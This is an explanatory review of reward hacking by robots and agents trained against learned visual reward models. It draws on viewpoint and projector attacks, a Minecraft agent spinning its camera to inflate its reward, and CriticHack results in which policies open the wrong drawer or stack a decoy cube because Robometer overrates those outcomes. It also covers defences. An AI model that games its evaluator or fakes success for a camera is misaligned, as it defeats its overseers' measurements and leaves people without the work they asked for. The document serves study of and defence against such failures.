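| Views used to make the pattern | Any wrong label | A label chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

The patterns made from more views were only slightly more visible. Success varied a good deal between objects. In the main test, on five other scenes, patterns made from 18 views produced a wrong label 74.9% of the time and the attacker's chosen label 32.0% of the time. Every method Han and colleagues tried failed to get a teddy bear labeled "sunscreen", which they attribute to how different the two look.

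A pattern made for one view still caused some wrong label about half the time from other views, so most of the difficulty lies in getting a particular answer from several positions, as a robot would have to do with several reward cameras. Han and colleagues could set the colour of each of the projector's 640,000 pixels to do this, whereas an arm that can only rearrange a few objects might find no arrangement that fools 18 cameras. Even a slight movement of the object ruins the projected pattern, so it would soon stop working on a workbench where the robot is moving things about.

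### When the robot carries the camera

Real robots often have a camera on the arm. *OHP-RL* (2026) used an arm with one camera on its hand and two more at the front and side, and *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) used a wrist camera and a side camera. Both used the cameras for observations. If engineers also used the wrist camera to score attempts, the robot's actions would determine both the scene and the viewing conditions, and the score would become *r*(*t*_*a*(*s*(*a*))). The robot could then search for a camera position from which the unfinished task looks finished.

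Image classifiers make mistakes from many viewpoints. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes and builds on ViewFool, an attack that searches for these viewpoints without changing the object. ViewFool first trains a neural radiance field, a network that learns from photographs to draw an object from any side. It then adjusts a bell-shaped distribution over the six numbers that set the camera's rotation and position, so that the views drawn from it cause as many errors as possible. Because this finds a region of bad views, the attack should still work if the camera is slightly misplaced. The search needs only the classifier's outputs.

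ResNet-50, a common classifier, labelled 85.6% of ordinary photographs correctly but only 8.3% of the pictures from ViewFool's camera positions. ViT-B/16, a newer type of network, fell from 92.9% to 25.7%. Ruan and colleagues then tried to remove this weakness through training, using computer models of 1,000 objects.

| Training | ResNet-50 at ViewFool's positions | ViT-B/16 at ViewFool's positions |
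|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 8.3% | 25.7% |
| Plus common views of the objects | 16.5% | 43.3% |
| Plus random views | 34.8% | 62.0% |
| Plus deliberately bad views | 59.8% | 82.8% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. The bottom row comes from a new, faster attack that looks for up to 15 separate regions of bad views per object. ViewFool took 8 hours per object on one graphics processor, and the new attack took 3 minutes. Objects of the same kind, such as different sofas, also had similar bad viewpoints. A robot that learned where to hold its camera for one drawer might therefore be able to use the same trick on another.

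The training helped less outside the test it was designed for. On videos of real objects, it raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 81.4% to 86.9% for cameras, but only from 76.3% to 76.7% for shoes. Most of those videos presumably show the objects from normal angles, where there is less to gain, but these results still give less reason to believe that the 59.8% would hold for real cameras.

A wrist camera can't reach every viewpoint that a virtual camera can. While the gripper holds a drawer handle, the camera has to stay close to the handle. But if the reward model scores only the final image, the robot can let go, back away and choose the camera's view.

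### Agents that learned to look away from the task

One experiment has shown an agent using its control of the view to raise a score that depends on a network's errors. Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, trained an agent in the video game Minecraft to find mistakes in a world model, which is a network that predicts the next frames of video from the agent's actions. The agent's reward grew with the prediction error. Güzel and colleagues wanted it to find rare but realistic situations, on which they could train the world model further. To keep the agent's behaviour realistic, they subtracted a penalty, so that the agent maximised

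E[*score*] − *c*·E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

KL measures how far the agent's choice of actions is from that of π_ref, a policy trained to imitate human players, and *c* sets the weight of the penalty.

With *c* = 0.5, the agent learned to whip the camera around. Late in training, its camera moved about twice as fast as in runs with *c* at 1.0 or 1.5, where the agents did not develop the habit. A fast turn is an easy way to cause large prediction errors because it changes the whole picture and may bring in scenery that could not be predicted from earlier frames. The world model kept training on the agent's recordings, but its error on them stayed high. The agents discovered 27 new combinations of actions across all the runs, none of which came from the camera-whipping agent.

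Güzel and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact value of *c* at which the habit appears is uncertain. A Minecraft player can also spin around freely, while a robot arm has to swing its whole hand at a limited speed. More generally for robots, training the network on an exploit does not always remove it. If the model could not learn to predict what comes into view, more examples of fast turns would not help much.

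An agent can also exploit its reward by staying in one place. Dharna and colleagues retell the story of an agent playing Pokémon Red that earned a reward whenever the screen showed something new. It stayed in one area of the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new images. Its programmer then required a bigger difference before a screen counted as new, and the agent went on to explore.

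Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its input. In the second case, the function works as designed, but the agent causes it to receive misleading observations. The simplest example is the cleaning robot that closes its eyes, imagined by Amodei and colleagues. The grasping hand is another, though it misled people rather than a reward function. One remedy Everitt and colleagues discuss is to base the reward on an estimate of the world built from all past observations. If a cup was on the table a moment ago, the estimate would still include it after the camera turned away, just as the cars with memory still kept track of a hidden sign. This helps less with the fake grasp, because every past image was misleading in the same way.

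### A second camera, or one that moves

None of these experiments measured how a second or moving reward camera affects a robot's training. The closest evidence is a comparison by Han and colleagues, which used classifiers and a projector. Patterns made for one view produced the chosen label in about one in ten tests from other positions, so a second camera would have caught most of them if the attacker had not planned for it. But a robot trains against all of its reward cameras from the start, and patterns made for five views worked better from unfamiliar positions than patterns made for one. Exploits that work on several cameras should therefore be rarer, but harder to catch by adding another.

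In a fake grasp, a hand that is a distance *g* in front of the object as seen from one camera appears *g*·sin φ to the side of it from a second camera at an angle φ to the first. If *g* is 10 cm, the sideways gap is 0.9 cm from a camera 5 degrees away, 5 cm from one 30 degrees away and 10 cm from one at a right angle. Two cameras far enough apart determine the hand's position in all three dimensions, so no position on the first camera's line of sight can fool both.

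The benefit also depends on how engineers combine the scores. Suppose the fake grasp works on one camera in 95% of attempts, and the invented reward model from before gives 0.1 to a failure and 0.9 to a success.

| How the score is calculated | Mean score of the fake | Success rate at which honest grasping earns more |
|---|---|---|
| One camera | 0.86 | above 95% |
| Average of two cameras | 0.48 | above 47.5% |
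| Lower of two cameras | 0.10 | any |

Averaging the cameras' scores still gives a clumsy robot a reason to fake success. Taking the lowest score removes that reason, but it also penalizes real successes more often. If each camera independently misreads 10% of real successes, only 81% get a high score from every camera with two cameras, and only 66% with four. A robot can also cause such misreadings, or benefit from them, by holding its arm in front of one lens, so engineers have to decide what score an attempt gets when a camera cannot see the object.

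A single camera that moves between attempts is cheaper. An exploit would have to work from a wider range of views, which would remove part of the advantage that a repeatable laboratory gives to narrow exploits, depending on how far the camera moves. Suppose the reward model detects a gap between hand and object only when it looks at least 2 cm wide to the camera. With the hand 10 cm in front of the object, the camera has to swing by at least 11.5 degrees to reveal the gap. A camera that swings at random by up to 10 degrees either way never reveals it, while one that swings by up to 30 degrees does so in 62% of attempts. The robot could respond by moving its hand to within 4 cm of the object, where the gap would go undetected even at 30 degrees. The grasp would still be fake, though a robot with its hand that close is nearer to learning the real one.

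Moving the camera only works as a defense if the policy can't tell where the camera is. If the policy receives images from the same camera, it may learn to put the robot's hand in the new line of sight each time. A separate scoring camera that moves where the policy can't see it would avoid this.

Random camera movement also limits a robot that carries its own reward camera. Ruan and colleagues applied randomised smoothing to the camera's position and rotation instead of to the pixels. By the earlier bound, if the camera's position during scoring varied at random by 2 cm in each direction, the robot would have to move the intended position by at least 5.1 cm to raise the mean score of an unchanged scene from 0.1 to 0.9. But a wrist camera can easily travel 5 cm, and ViewFool searches for whole regions of bad views, which small random movements may not escape.

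Wide camera movements can make the reward model less accurate, because it has to score scenes from unusual positions. ResNet-50's 8.3% comes from the worst positions an attack could find. Random positions should be far less harmful, but a model trained on one camera angle may still misjudge properly done work seen from another. The results with random views suggest that engineers should vary the camera both when training the reward model and when using it.

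## What robots trained against visual reward models have learned to do

In one early experiment, a real robot arm rewarded by an image classifier learned none of its three tasks until the researchers changed how they trained the classifier. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) tried to train the arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into a gap on a shelf. For each task, they supplied 80 pictures of the finished job and trained a small network to estimate the probability that a camera image showed success. The robot's reward was the logarithm of that probability.

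Such a classifier learns from a limited set of failures. Reinforcement learning then takes the robot to scenes unlike any in that set, and the classifier may give some of them a high probability of success. Singh and colleagues argue that preventing this would require a set of failures covering everything the robot could bring about, which nobody can collect in advance.

### Asking a person about the highest scores

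Singh and colleagues combined two remedies, one of which was to ask a person for labels. At regular intervals, a person judged whether the task was done in the image with the highest estimated probability of success since the last question, and the answer became a new training example for the classifier. A common alternative is to ask about the images on which a classifier is least certain, but they found that this did not work well. A policy moves towards high scores, so the classifier's most harmful mistakes are failures that it scores highly, and their rule selects those images.

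The other remedy, which some of them had developed earlier under the name VICE, treats every image recorded during training as an example of failure. If the robot keeps returning to a scene with an undeserved high score, that scene appears often among the failures and its score falls. This rule also labels real successes as failures, so the classifier needs enough correctly labeled pictures of success to outweigh the mislabeled ones. The person's answers supply more of these correct labels.

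| | Mug onto coaster | Cloth over box | Book onto shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained once | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With questions to a person | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| With recorded images as failures | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| With both | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Questions asked | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Steps of training | 6,200 | 25,000 | 19,000 |

Each percentage is a success rate over 10 trials. The person judged at most about one image in 250, and training took between 90 minutes and four hours.

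The zeros in the top row are weaker evidence of exploitation than they seem. In simulated versions of similar tasks, Singh and colleagues also trained robots on a perfectly accurate reward that only registered success or failure. On the door-opening task, this failed in four of five runs, as did the simple classifier. A robot that almost never succeeds by chance learns little even from a perfectly accurate reward of this kind, and this may be partly why the real arm failed. They also smoothed their classifiers so that scores would rise gradually as the robot got closer to its goal, which probably helped too. They do not describe the scenes that fooled the simple classifier, so we can't tell whether a person would have found them strange.

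### High scores for the wrong object

Training a new classifier for every task is laborious, and more recent reward models are meant to score any task from a video and an instruction. Most robot recordings show successes, so these models also need examples of failure. To create them for RoboReward, Lee and colleagues paired existing videos with new instructions. A recording of a robot placing a pepper in a pot became an example of partial success for an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, and of failure for an instruction to clean the pot. They also cut successful recordings short. On a scale from 1 to 5, the smaller version of RoboReward was off by an average of 0.85 points when trained with these examples and 1.45 points without them.

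The larger version had an average error of 0.67 on 2,831 examples that people had checked, the lowest of 22 models. Lee and colleagues also found in simulation that reward models with a lower average error tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But an average error does not show which attempts a model overrates, and a policy can exploit a small group of overrated attempts that barely affects the average.

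*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) found such a group. The paper introduces a rival reward model, Robometer, trained on more than a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot. For each image, the model estimates how far the task has progressed and the probability that it is complete. It also learned to judge which of two recordings better fits an instruction. In some of these pairs, one recording showed a different task and was labelled as zero progress.

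A test on a real robot arm compared the two reward models, starting from a general-purpose policy that succeeded in 20% of trials. After at most 45 minutes of reinforcement learning on Robometer's scores, the arm succeeded in 17 of 20 trials (85%), compared with 11 of 20 (55%) using the smaller version of RoboReward. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about one comparison in twelve. The difference was clearer on a two-stage task, where the arm succeeded in 70% of trials with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward.

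Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving the highest score to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. Because the scores also determined when an attempt ended, a false high score rewarded the mistake and ended the attempt before the robot could correct it. They do not report how often this happened in training. Robometer's examples of mismatched tasks seem to have fixed the problem, at least for the tasks they tried.

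### Two drawers and one instruction

In their *CriticHack* experiments, Luo and colleagues then found the same kind of error in Robometer itself. Their simulated drawer task uses a cabinet with a closed middle drawer and a partly open upper drawer, and the instruction is "open the middle drawer". An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. An unsuccessful attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if it opens the upper drawer by more than another 20 mm. The simulator's record of the drawers' positions determines the outcome, and the reward model never receives this record.

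Luo and colleagues froze Robometer and used its estimated probability of success, computed from eight images of the attempt, as the only reward. To check whether the task or the algorithm could explain a rise in wrong-object failures, they also trained the same starting policy with the same algorithm on the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They tested every policy from the same 512 starting conditions. The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%.

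| Reward used in training | Training runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger version | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

These figures are uncertain by about 3 to 5 points either way, but the difference between learned and measured rewards is too consistent to be chance. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more runs of each kind. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 7.4 points in all eight Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 points in all eight control runs.

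The success rate rose in every one of these runs, so somebody who monitored only that number would have been pleased. It would have risen further if the robots had been trained on the simulator's measurement, but a person training a real robot has no such figure for comparison.

Luo and colleagues also traced where the new failures came from, using a second starting policy on a different drawer layout. They compared 2,560 attempts before and after training from identical starting conditions. Training eliminated most ordinary failures, turning 302 into successes and 189 into wrong-object failures, in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

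Robometer's published recipe, in the third row, shows how a confidence threshold can make a reward worse. It subtracts up to one point for every step and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success passes .6. On drawer attempts that Luo and colleagues had collected in other runs, this threshold stopped 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It stopped the wrong-object failures at step 236 of 300 on average and the successes at step 295, so the robot was penalized for about 60 fewer steps when it opened the wrong drawer. Wrong-object failures still scored higher than successes with the threshold at .5 or .7.

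### A good average that hides a bad group

Before training, people often check how well a reward model's scores separate successes from failures. One measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Robometer's value was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, which looks good.

The failures consisted of 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, most of which achieved little. Against the others, a success scored higher with probability .914. Against wrong-object failures the probability was .539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

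(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850.

Wrong-object failures make up only a sixth of all failures, so the poor result on them counts for only a sixth of the total. But training makes these failures more common.

### What a penalty for change predicts

Why training should increase both outcomes at once follows from a short calculation. Suppose the starting policy produces attempts of type *i* with probability *p*_*i*, and that this type earns reward *r*_*i*. Training chooses new probabilities *q*_*i*, but pays a penalty for moving away from the old ones. It maximises

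Σ *q*_*i* *r*_*i* − β Σ *q*_*i* log(*q*_*i*/*p*_*i*),

where the second sum is the KL divergence that Güzel and colleagues used to keep their Minecraft agent close to human play, and β is the weight of the penalty. At the best choice, shifting a little probability from one type to another gains nothing. The derivative

*r*_*i* − β(log(*q*_*i*/*p*_*i*) + 1)

must therefore be the same for every type. Solving for *q*_*i* gives

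*q*_*i* = *p*_*i* exp(*r*_*i*/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* = Σ *p*_*j* exp(*r*_*j*/β) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Every type of attempt grows or shrinks according to its reward.

When β is large, so that the policy changes only a little, exp(*r*_*i*/β) is roughly 1 + *r*_*i*/β, and the formula becomes

*q*_*i* ≈ *p*_*i* (1 + (*r*_*i* − *r̄*)/β),

where *r̄* is the starting policy's mean reward. A type of attempt becomes more frequent exactly when it earns more than the mean. For a whole class of attempts, such as all wrong-object failures, the class's mean reward takes the place of *r*_*i*. It makes no difference whether the class scores higher than successes. It only has to score higher than the average of what the robot does now, and a clumsy robot's average is low.

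Robometer gave the starting policy's successes a mean score of .64, its wrong-object failures .61 and all its attempts together .32, so the remaining 68.7% of attempts must have averaged about .18. If, to simplify, we assume that every attempt in a class scores exactly the class's mean, the formula gives the following shares.

| Penalty weight β | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
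| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 18.4% | 58.4% |
| 0.5 | 29.7% | 23.0% | 47.3% |
| 0.25 | 42.3% | 30.8% | 26.9% |
| 0.1 | 60.7% | 36.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.01 | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

Wrong-object failures keep growing until the other failures have almost disappeared, because the small advantage of .64 over .61 begins to matter only at that point. Stopping training early does not avoid the problem. In the runs from the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had already risen by 0.7 points after ten rounds of training, and by 3.8 points after forty.

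The full training runs had no explicit penalty of this kind, but the algorithm adjusted its learning rate to keep each update small, and training stopped after 40 rounds, which should have a similar effect. Luo and colleagues tested the formula against the outcome of training, using the individual scores of all 512 starting attempts instead of three averages. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight Robometer runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2. The formula only models changes in how often existing behaviours occur, while real training also creates new ones, so it predicts the direction of a change better than its size. With another reward, a classifier trained on the simulator's labels, it predicted a 33-point rise in success, but the actual rise was 16 points.

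My simplified table is also misleading at the bottom. When the penalty is very weak, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring attempts, and a class's mean score no longer matters. If those attempts are wrong-object failures, successes will decline.

### Twenty-four ways to move

Luo and colleagues saw this happen in a more restricted experiment. Their robot used a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into movements. They kept the network fixed and trained only the choice among 24 noise sequences, so the robot had 24 ways to attempt the drawer. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 test attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, while Robometer's mean score rose from .30 to .79. When they trained the same choice on the simulator's measurement, the robot succeeded in 54 of 64 attempts, but Robometer's mean score for those attempts was lower, at .62.

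All five drawer runs of this kind with Robometer increased wrong-object failures, even though there were only 24 options. Wei, Guo and Yu could try thousands of sticker positions, and for many faces none worked. A robot can reach the drawer error more easily because opening the wrong drawer requires no precise pose. A reward model that overrates this error does so for many similar movements, so even a small set of options is likely to include one.

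The error depends on the reward model. With LIV, which measures how well the final picture matches the instruction, wrong-object failures did not increase in any of six drawer runs. But with LIV they increased in all four runs of a stacking task when the wrong cube was blue and the right one red, a color difference that should have been easy to score correctly. Across both tasks and both models, 11 of the 20 restricted runs ended with more wrong-object failures.

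### Swapping the cubes

The full training runs on the stacking task show how much can depend on the positions of the objects. A bright red cube and a decoy cube lie on the table, one higher than the other in the camera image. The robot has to put the bright red cube on a wooden block. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half with each cube, and it chose a cube mostly by position.

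In the hardest version the decoy was also red, though slightly less bright. Robometer gave the starting policy's stacks the following mean scores.

| Cube on the block | Taken from the upper position | Taken from the lower position |
|---|---|---|
| Bright red (correct) | .55 | .73 |
| Decoy | .52 | .67 |

Taking a cube from the lower position added .15 to .18 to the score, while taking the correct cube added .03 to .06. The policy in effect chooses a position, so the reward for a decoy stack should be compared with the reward for a correct stack rather than for a failed attempt. When the decoy is in the lower position, decoy stacks earn .67 and correct stacks earn .55, so training should favour the decoy. When the cubes swap positions, correct stacks earn .73 and decoy stacks earn .52.

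Luo and colleagues made these predictions before training. With the decoy in the lower position, three Robometer runs raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on the simulator's record of success reduced them to zero. With the cubes swapped, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero under Robometer as well. An engineer who tried only the second arrangement would have concluded that Robometer can tell two similar reds apart, when it had rewarded the right cube largely because that cube was in the position it scored higher.

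They also mixed in training attempts with a blue decoy, and Robometer gave very low scores for stacking it. With the correct cube still in the upper position, the policy no longer stacked either decoy. It had the same position preference with both decoys, and the low scores for the blue one shifted that preference towards the correct side. Training with an easily recognised decoy can therefore stop a policy from stacking one that is harder to recognise, at least if the policy treats them alike.

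### On a real cabinet

Luo and colleagues then ran the drawer policies, which had trained only in simulation, on a real Franka Research 3 arm in front of a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet. They tested three training runs for each reward, with 40 trials per run in mixed order, and ran 120 trials of the starting policy. They added the bottom row of the table later, using a modified reward described below.

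| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on re-rendered Robometer scores | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer more than twice as often as those trained on the simulator's measurement. The three Robometer policies did so in 9, 11 and 9 of their 40 trials, compared with 3, 5 and 4 for the others. The gap is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The gains in success are too small to be sure of with this many trials.

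The learned habit therefore persisted outside the simulator, with real friction and real drawers. It was not tested against a change in the reward camera, because the training on real images used no reward model. But Luo and colleagues ran Robometer on the videos of the starting policy's 120 trials. Wrong-object failures scored .59 on average, successes .34 and other failures .01. By the rule above, training directly on the real robot would have increased wrong-object failures too.

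### Checking a reward before training

Engineers can apply the rule before any reinforcement learning. They let the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, label each one as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score them all with the reward model. They then compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures could replace, which are all attempts on the drawer task and the correct stacks in the stacking task. If the wrong-object failures score higher, training will probably make them more common.

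The test takes 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in one training run. It gave the right answer in all nine cases Luo and colleagues examined, and they had made seven of the nine predictions before training. On a real robot, a person would have to label the videos.

A test like this can only warn about failures that somebody has thought to label and that the starting policy already commits. If a strange pose earned an undeserved high score but occurred once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 512 attempts would have a 5% chance of including it. Singh and colleagues' rule of asking about the highest scores might complement the test, because it requires no list of expected failures. It would also have caught the wrong drawer quickly, because 13 of the top 16 attempts were wrong-object failures when Luo and colleagues ranked 20,992 attempts from one set of experiments by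 Robometer's score. Nobody has tried combining the two on these tasks.

### Putting the other objects back

If the test flags a reward, the engineers have to change the reward, since milder training would only slow the growth of wrong-object failures. One attempted fix scored each video twice, once with the real instruction and once with an instruction that named the wrong drawer, and subtracted the second score from the first. This penalised successes, because when the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer gave a mean score of .75 to attempts that had opened the middle drawer and .60 to attempts that had opened the upper one.

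Luo and colleagues had more success changing the pictures. After each simulated attempt, they restored the saved state of the scene and returned every object the instruction did not name to its original position. They then rendered the eight images again and gave them to the same Robometer. An attempt that had opened only the upper drawer now looked as if no drawer had moved. Its mean score fell from .61 to .19, below the overall mean of .27, while successes still averaged .61.

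With these scores, wrong-object failures on the drawer task rose by only 1.9 points and success rose by 14.1, nearly the same as with the simulator's own measurement. In the stacking arrangement that had produced 69% wrong stacks, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. The real arm also improved (last row of the hardware table). Luo and colleagues found that a second rendering alone was not enough, because 47 to 91 of 128 attempts then produced wrong stacks.

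This repair resembles masking the runner's input in You Shall Not Pass, where the runner won again once it no longer received the attacker's position. In both cases, removing one part of the input shows which part caused the error. Training with a blunter rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, reduced successes from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer that far.

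The method needs a simulator that can restore the scene, so on a real workbench somebody would have to edit the images instead. It also assumes that the instruction names everything that is supposed to move, so a robot told to clear the table would lose its reward for clearing the cups, which the instruction doesn't name.

### Are these adversarial inputs?

When the instruction named the middle drawer, an image of an open upper drawer is an adversarial input to the reward model in the broad sense. It has little else in common with a sticker that makes a classifier label a whole scene as a toaster, because the image is ordinary and the starting policy often produced it before any search for high scores began.

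The error probably occurs across a wide range of camera positions, though these experiments did not test this. Luo and colleagues never moved the reward camera, and they placed the camera for their real cabinet where it had been in simulation. The best reason to expect the error to persist comes from their tests with altered instructions. Robometer's scores for the drawer videos fell to about .01 when the instruction was to pick up a cup, but they hardly depended on which drawer the instruction named. Such an error does not depend on a particular arrangement of pixels, and an open upper drawer looks like an open drawer from any useful angle. Liang and colleagues found the same kind of mistake with a different reward model, robot and task, which also suggests that it needs no special viewpoint.

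The stacking results could be more fragile. If the camera moved to the other side of the table, Robometer's bias toward cubes from the lower position might weaken, or even reverse so that the same training would favour the other cube. Moving the camera between attempts might remove this kind of error.

Changing the instruction can also produce errors that no robot could exploit, because the robot doesn't control the wording. When Luo and colleagues replaced "middle" with "bottom" in the instruction, Robometer's mean score for attempts that had opened the middle drawer rose from .68 to .76. A person could cause such a mistake by wording an instruction carelessly.

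Luo and colleagues' labels would class an attempt that scored highly through a meaningless pose or arrangement as an "other failure". Of the 256 attempts with the highest Robometer scores among the 20,992 they ranked, 156 were wrong-object failures, 100 were successes and none was an "other failure". This is good evidence that meaningless patterns were not what training rewarded there, but it does not rule them out entirely. In the restricted runs, about 21 of 1,325 "other failures" passed Robometer's test for success. Luo and colleagues do not describe these attempts, and some may have been ordinary near misses that opened the middle drawer almost far enough.

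A language model can output any string of words, and reinforcement learning against reward models for text has found gibberish that scores highly. The drawer robots had much less freedom, started from human demonstrations and made only 5,040 attempts per run, which all favour mistakes that the policy already makes. Singh and colleagues' arm, which learned from scratch against a small classifier trained on few examples, had a better chance of finding something bizarre. They report its success rates but not what it did when it failed.
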